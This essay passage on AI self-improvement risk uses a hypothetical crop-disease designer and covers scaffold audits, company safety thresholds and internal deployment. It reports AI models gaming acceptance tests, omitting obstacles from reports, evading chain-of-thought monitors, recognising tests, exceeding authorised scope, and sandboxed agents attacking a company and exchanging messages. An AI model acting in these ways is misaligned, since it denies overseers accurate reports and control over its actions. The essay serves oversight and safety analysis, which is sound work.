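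Suppose the crop-disease designer finds a trick that fools its acceptance test and then trains its language model on its most successful projects. Its owners might expect it to become slightly worse at making leaf classifiers. These experiments suggest it could also become less honest in its reports to them.

This doesn't mean that specialising a model is usually harmful. The model trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred harmless training examples could reverse it. The effect also requires a model that already has broad behaviour. TinyCNN can only output the name of a disease, so bad training could at worst make it misdiagnose leaves. A narrow product is therefore safer if it never had other abilities than if it is a general model trained to focus on one job.

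### The pull towards agents

Even if narrow systems are safer, people may not want them. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool instead of an agent. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and shows it to a person, while an agent goes on to take the action itself. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

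Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. People generally want results rather than advice, and a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. Suppose the crop-disease designer takes an hour to prepare a revision and an engineer takes an hour to check it. However fast the designer becomes, the pair can at most double its current speed. Its owners therefore gain more from removing the engineer as the designer improves.

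The person may also stop adding anything. In one form of chess, people and computers play as teams. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. Suppose the service has 10,000 unlabelled photographs, of which 1% show a rare disease, and its agronomists have time to diagnose 500. A random 500 would include about five that show the disease. A designer that picks the photographs its classifier is least sure about might find many more. Gwern treats this choice as a kind of action, along with choosing how long to compute, how to train and which network to build, and by this standard even automated architecture search is partly an agent.

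He adds that an agent can always match a tool by not acting when action wouldn't help. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to hold back, which a safety-conscious owner would doubt.

Gwern's examples also suggest a compromise, because choosing which photographs to label requires no access to bank accounts, phones or the designer's own code. The service could let the designer make thousands of choices freely inside a training run but require the engineer's approval for anything outside it. The designer would then keep much of the benefit that Gwern attributes to acting, although waiting for approval would still slow it down.

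People may loosen such limits one at a time. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most valuable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The designer might suggest that farmers would get coffee-rust warnings two weeks sooner if it could install updates on their phones without review. This could be true, and the service could agree without being deceived.

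Drexler thinks there is little commercial reason to build agents that pursue open-ended goals and modify themselves, because customers pay for services, and a good set of AI services can provide whatever service they want. He still expects people to build such agents unless someone actively prevents it, because many want general AI for its own sake. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies already try to make their systems more agentic because this makes business sense and users want it.

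This pressure is weaker on the agricultural service than on its supplier. The service gains nothing from a leaf classifier that can also do unrelated tasks, and no general agent would fit on a cheap phone without a connection. But the supplier can sell to every industry if its designer handles any request, and a designer that improves itself costs less to maintain. So the market may produce plenty of narrow products while rewarding the most general and autonomous designers. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but those limits would have to apply to the supplier.

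### Where the generality goes

The effect of narrow scope on the risk of a runaway depends on which system has the broad abilities, and whether that system can use its own results to improve itself. The agricultural service could choose between several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the broad abilities are | Risk of a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers tune a published leaf network | In the engineers | Practically none |
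| A leaf-only designer that can't change itself | In its language model | Very low |
| A leaf-only designer that rewrites its scaffold | In its language model and any tools it adds | Low if people review the changes, since it might otherwise speed up within its task |
| A designer for any customer, which only engineers can change | In the designer | Moderate, and higher if engineers approve its suggestions without reading them |
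| A designer for any customer, which installs its own products and trains its own model | In the designer, and growing | Highest, however narrow the products are |

Limiting AI systems to narrow tasks reduces risk most when the AI that designs them is also limited, when engineers decide which of its results it may keep, and when the limits cover any other AI system it can call on. If the designer can send hard problems to a general agent, most of the protection is lost, because that agent can do the work the designer isn't allowed to do. Leaving an ability out of a system is more reliable than telling the system not to use it.

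The limits make little difference for this job. A designer that can't change itself could still search for better networks, test them in the field and recommend improvements to its own software. An engineer might install five of those improvements a year, and the farmers would get nearly the same classifiers. The limits are a much greater drawback for a company whose business is improving AI, because improvements to the designer are its product.

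## Can limits on scope be checked and kept?

Suppose the supplier of the crop-disease designer promises the agricultural service that the designer can edit its notes and search settings, but never its language model, its permissions or its acceptance test. An inspector with access to the right computer could check part of this promise in minutes. Checking the rest would require months of records, which AI companies rarely show to outsiders.

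### What an inspector would look at

The weights are the easiest part to check. An inspector can compute a short fingerprint of the file that holds them, which changes if any number in the file changes. If the fingerprints from January and March match, and the designer is running that file, nobody has retrained the model. But the system around the model may still have learned to do much more.

The scaffold is ordinary code, so an inspector can compare it with last month's version. But it's supposed to change, so the inspector also has to judge what each change does. Ten lines that connect the designer to a general agent could widen the designer's abilities more than a thousand lines that tidy its logs.

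The process that produces the next version matters most for a runaway, and it is the hardest to inspect because the finished system contains little trace of it. An inspector would need to know who or what proposed each change, which tests it passed, who approved it and how many machine-hours it took. For example, if the designer made 400 changes in a month and one engineer approved them all in 20 hours, each change got an average of three minutes of review. Human review would then be a formality, even though the weights and scaffold might both look fine.

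### The proposal to audit scaffolds

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that companies already test models with good scaffolds under these frameworks, but mostly schedule new tests after training events, such as the end of post-training or a large increase in computing power. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between two assessments, the change does not trigger a new test.

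They therefore want auditors to track whether a scaffold is extending itself. This would produce some false alarms because, under their stationarity dichotomy, a growing set of reachable changes makes continued improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score rose a lot while its language model stayed the same, so an audit of the model alone would have found no change. But the higher score doesn't show whether the new scaffold let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or only made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes.

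The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, would separate these possibilities by giving one model four scaffolds in turn:

- S0 has no tools.
- S1 lets the agent run tests.
- S2 also lets it search the code.
- S3 also lets it write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would face the same tasks, and the agent would go through every round even after passing a test. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving it at least once is

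1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a better scaffold raises *p*, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, from 10% to 40%. With 20 attempts, the old scaffold would already have solved the task 88% of the time. But if *p* was zero under the old scaffold, no number of attempts would have helped, so a scaffold that raises *p* above zero lets the agent do a task it couldn't do before.

The hypothesis predicts that coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, and that it will level off higher whenever a new tool extends the agent's reach. Only with S3 could that level rise during a run. The hypothesis fails if coverage is the same with all four scaffolds, in which case an audit of the model would miss nothing on them. It also fails if gains shrink with all four as they do for human programmers, regardless of what the agent can reach.

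A rise with S3 would be more informative than no rise, because a short run may not give the agent time to build a useful tool. Coverage is also only a lower bound on what the agent can reach, because with more attempts the agent might solve a task that it failed 20 times.

The agricultural service could use the same idea without waiting for the experiment. It could keep a set of 50 tasks that the designer isn't meant to do, such as reading X-rays, and test the designer on them whenever it gains a tool, a permission or a connection to another system. If the designer starts to succeed, its abilities have outgrown its stated scope. Testing it after each of the 400 monthly changes instead would cost $80,000 a month, at $200 a time.

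### Thresholds for self-improvement

The companies' own thresholds mostly concern how much AI contributes to research. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consulted the frameworks in August 2026, when the current versions were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4. The Google DeepMind entries in the table, however, follow version 3.0, from September 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

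| Framework | What it measures | What crossing it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whether a model helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same people |
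| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Whether the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use | Google DeepMind's own review bodies |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still tighter security, and the same kind of review | The same bodies |
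| Anthropic | Whether AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | An assessment in the company's published Risk Reports | Anthropic's leadership |
| EU code | No fixed level; companies set their own risk tiers and consider whether a model can improve itself or automate AI research | Safeguards, and reports to the EU's AI Office | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |

None of these thresholds measures whether a system has stayed within a narrow scope. A designer that only makes leaf classifiers could revise itself every hour without crossing any of the company thresholds, because it would barely affect AI research as a whole.

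Some thresholds are also triggered late. Suppose AI progress sped up to five times its old pace, and OpenAI waited three months to be sure that the change would last. By then, the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. For this reason, OpenAI's Critical level also has an earlier trigger, which is an agent that does research better than human scientists, but this is harder to measure.

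A threshold is also a weak limit if crossing it obliges the company to do little. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause when it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), a report on the models' tests and safeguards, has a section on self-improvement. OpenAI determined that Astra "meets the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement capabilities" and that Sol does not, according to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the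 same ratings. According to OpenAI, none of the three models in the earlier GPT-5.6 family had reached High.

OpenAI describes Astra as the first High model it is deploying externally, so a model used only by its staff may have reached that level earlier.

OpenAI used five tests. Two belong to an initial stage, in which the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed and write a faster version of a calculation for one of the company's chips. In the second stage, it has to:

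- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improve a trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power
- build models for machine-learning competitions, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions.

This is much of what an automated AI designer does, but someone else has always chosen the task and the measure of success. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether Astra could choose a good research question, something agents did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' study. They also don't directly measure how much Astra helps OpenAI's researchers, which is what the High level is about. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a great picture, but good enough when combined with OpenAI staff's experience of using the model.

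Other findings in the card make it harder to rely on any test of Astra's behaviour. As thezvi reports, Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

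OpenAI warns that a model doing research could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but if nobody noticed, it could weaken the safety measures for later models. Anyone inspecting how a successor model was developed therefore needs records that don't come from the model doing the research, such as logs from the computers that ran the experiments.

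### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic with the company's policy. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

Anthropic had put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2 in its August risk report. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish has since accepted many of METR's conclusions.

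Cotra and Anthropic could agree on every number and still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a twofold speedup and Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled. The company has reached the threshold if all acceleration counts, but not if only AI's contribution does. METR estimates that the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI's contribution is a factor of only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

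How a company treats uncertainty matters just as much. METR's central estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, but its confidence interval reached well above 2. Given that result, a company that waits for its central estimate to reach 2 would not yet have acted, but one that acts when it can no longer rule out 2 would have. The second rule makes more sense for a safety threshold, because safeguards take time to build and the pace may still be rising.

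A company can settle these questions in advance by stating what it will measure, what baseline it will use and how much confidence it will require. Otherwise it has to interpret its own threshold when crossing it would be most inconvenient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

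OpenAI had evidently specified what the model was allowed to do, so this is good evidence that stating a limit isn't enough to keep a system within it. Small failure rates add up quickly when an agent takes many actions. Suppose the crop-disease designer oversteps its instructions in one action out of 1,000, and each project takes 200 actions. If the lapses are independent, the share of projects with at least one is

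1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The public reports don't show how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its scope or how serious the failures were. They do show that OpenAI found the problem in testing before the public release, and acted on it.

Limits built into the computer system are stronger than instructions, but they can fail too. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

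OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted part of a computer system. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. It also monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

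Several layers of protection can be much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of violations independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the layers share a weakness, as a monitor and a reviewer built on the same language model might, close to 10% could get past.

### AI used inside companies

Most public information about a model appears when its developer releases it, which may be too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is about the risks of internal deployment, meaning the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it. The most advanced systems start this way, and some may never be released. They may also have more permissions and fewer safeguards than the versions customers get.

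Companies have a strong reason to keep their best systems to themselves, because a system that automates AI research helps its owner build a better one, and releasing it would help competitors catch up. Stix and colleagues warn that by using such systems privately, a company could gain a lot of power before governments noticed, or unknowingly let a system with hidden goals work on its successors.

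Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read broadly enough to cover a company's internal use of its AI systems, and some explicitly include it. But a company could contest a broad reading, so clear wording would be better. Other industries offer precedents for oversight before a product reaches the market. Rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, they found, commonly involve risk assessments, limits on internal access and the sharing of safety information.

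They recommend that AI companies do five things:

- test systems for covert pursuit of the wrong goals before using them internally
- limit which staff can use the systems, and for what
- set up a board to oversee decisions about internal use, and a team to monitor it
- give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins
- plan with governments for emergencies.

These recommendations are for highly advanced systems with broad abilities. Stix and colleagues think small, specialised systems are usually much less likely to cause severe harm when companies use them internally. A leaf classifier therefore wouldn't need its own oversight board, but a general AI system that designed it might.

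By November 2026, OpenAI had adopted measures similar to some of these. It reviews models before internal use and monitors them afterwards. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All of this happens inside OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. A government agency that received a model's system card before internal use could object before the model started work on its successor.
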